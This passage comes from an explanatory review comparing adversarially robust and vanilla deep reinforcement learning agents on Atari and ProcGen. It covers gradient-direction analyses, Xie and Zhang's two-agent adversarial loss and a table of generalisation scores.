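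In BankHeist, the principal direction from one set of ordinary episodes scored 0.84 on another. The direction from blurred episodes scored 0.10, and the one from episodes with altered brightness and contrast scored 0.31. An agent's weak points on altered images therefore largely differ from those on ordinary images. Robust training searches for weak points only near ordinary images, which may be why its protection carries over so poorly to altered ones.

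For SA-DDQN agents, the principal directions were concentrated on a few separate pixels, in different locations from those for vanilla agents. This seems to conflict with the 2022 paper's claim that robust and vanilla agents share sensitive directions. The findings can both be true because an image has thousands of dimensions, and a perturbation can harm two agents without being the most harmful one for either.

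The size of the gradient also varied more from state to state in robust agents in RoadRunner and Freeway, which Korkmaz describes as extreme instability. The comparison standardises the gradients, so it measures how spiky they are, not how large. A confident agent tends to have spiky gradients. With two actions and a temperature of 1, the gradient is proportional to the probability of the other action, which is 0.475 if the preferred action leads by 0.1 and 0.007 if it leads by 5. An agent with wide margins in most states and near-ties in a few therefore has gradients close to zero with occasional large jumps, even if it is no easier to fool than a vanilla agent.

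### Adversaries built for generalisation

Korkmaz tested Atari agents trained against small pixel changes, and the results may not extend to all worst-case training. On the simulated Humanoid, the SA penalty raised the return even without an attack. An adversary can also target differences between levels instead of small pixel changes. Xie and Zhang's two-agent method does this, and it improved average test scores on ProcGen.

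Their method has no perturbation radius. Each agent instead treats the other agent's encoding of an observation as a perturbed version of its own. With $\psi$ for an encoder and $\pi$ for a policy, agent 1's loss is

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_1(\cdot|\psi_1(s))\,\|\,\pi_1(\cdot|\psi_2(s))\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_2(\cdot|\psi_2(s))\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|\psi_1(s))\big)\Big]$$

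The first divergence measures how much agent 2's encoding disturbs agent 1, and the second measures how much agent 1's encoding disturbs agent 2. With divergences of 0.05 and 0.30 and $\alpha = 1$, the extra term is −0.25, so agent 1 lowers its loss by being disturbed less and disturbing agent 2 more. Agent 2's policy stays fixed during this update.

Xie and Zhang motivate this with a lower bound on the return after a policy update. Two of its terms measure how much an agent's actions change when the same situation appears in the visual styles of two different levels. The bound averages over pairs of levels but takes the worst case over situations, so it combines both aims of regularisation. It is also extremely loose, because with the experiments' discount factor of 0.999 it multiplies the change in actions by about four million times the largest advantage. The agent never sees one situation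 in two styles, so the loss doesn't measure this change directly and uses the other agent's encoder as a substitute.

The next table breaks down the test scores, averaged over all of training. DAAC is an earlier generalisation method that uses separate networks for the policy and the value function.

| Game | PPO | DAAC | PPO with the adversarial loss (agent 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 0.49 | 1.19 | 7.90 |
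| BossFight | 6.20 | 4.66 | 7.96 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.16 | 1.85 | 2.77 |
| Chaser | 2.63 | 1.96 | 4.22 |
| Climber | 3.23 | 3.30 | 4.47 |
| CoinRun | 4.59 | 6.74 | 6.71 |
| Dodgeball | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| FruitBot | 1.04 | −0.86 | 8.03 |

The adversarial loss clearly beat PPO in six games, though in CoinRun it did no better than DAAC. Scores on the training levels also rose, so part of the gain may come from faster learning rather than better transfer to new levels. The results still count against the broad claim that adversarial training prevents generalisation. They do not test the narrower claim about small pixel changes, because the study included neither the SA penalty nor RADIAL and did not attack its agents.

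Korkmaz complains in the survey that researchers who develop robust training rarely use the generalisation tests that others have proposed. Researchers who study generalisation also rarely test their agents against adversarial attacks. The size of the trade-off between robustness to attacks and generalisation will remain largely a guess until someone tests the same agents on small attacks, graded changes in brightness and unseen levels.
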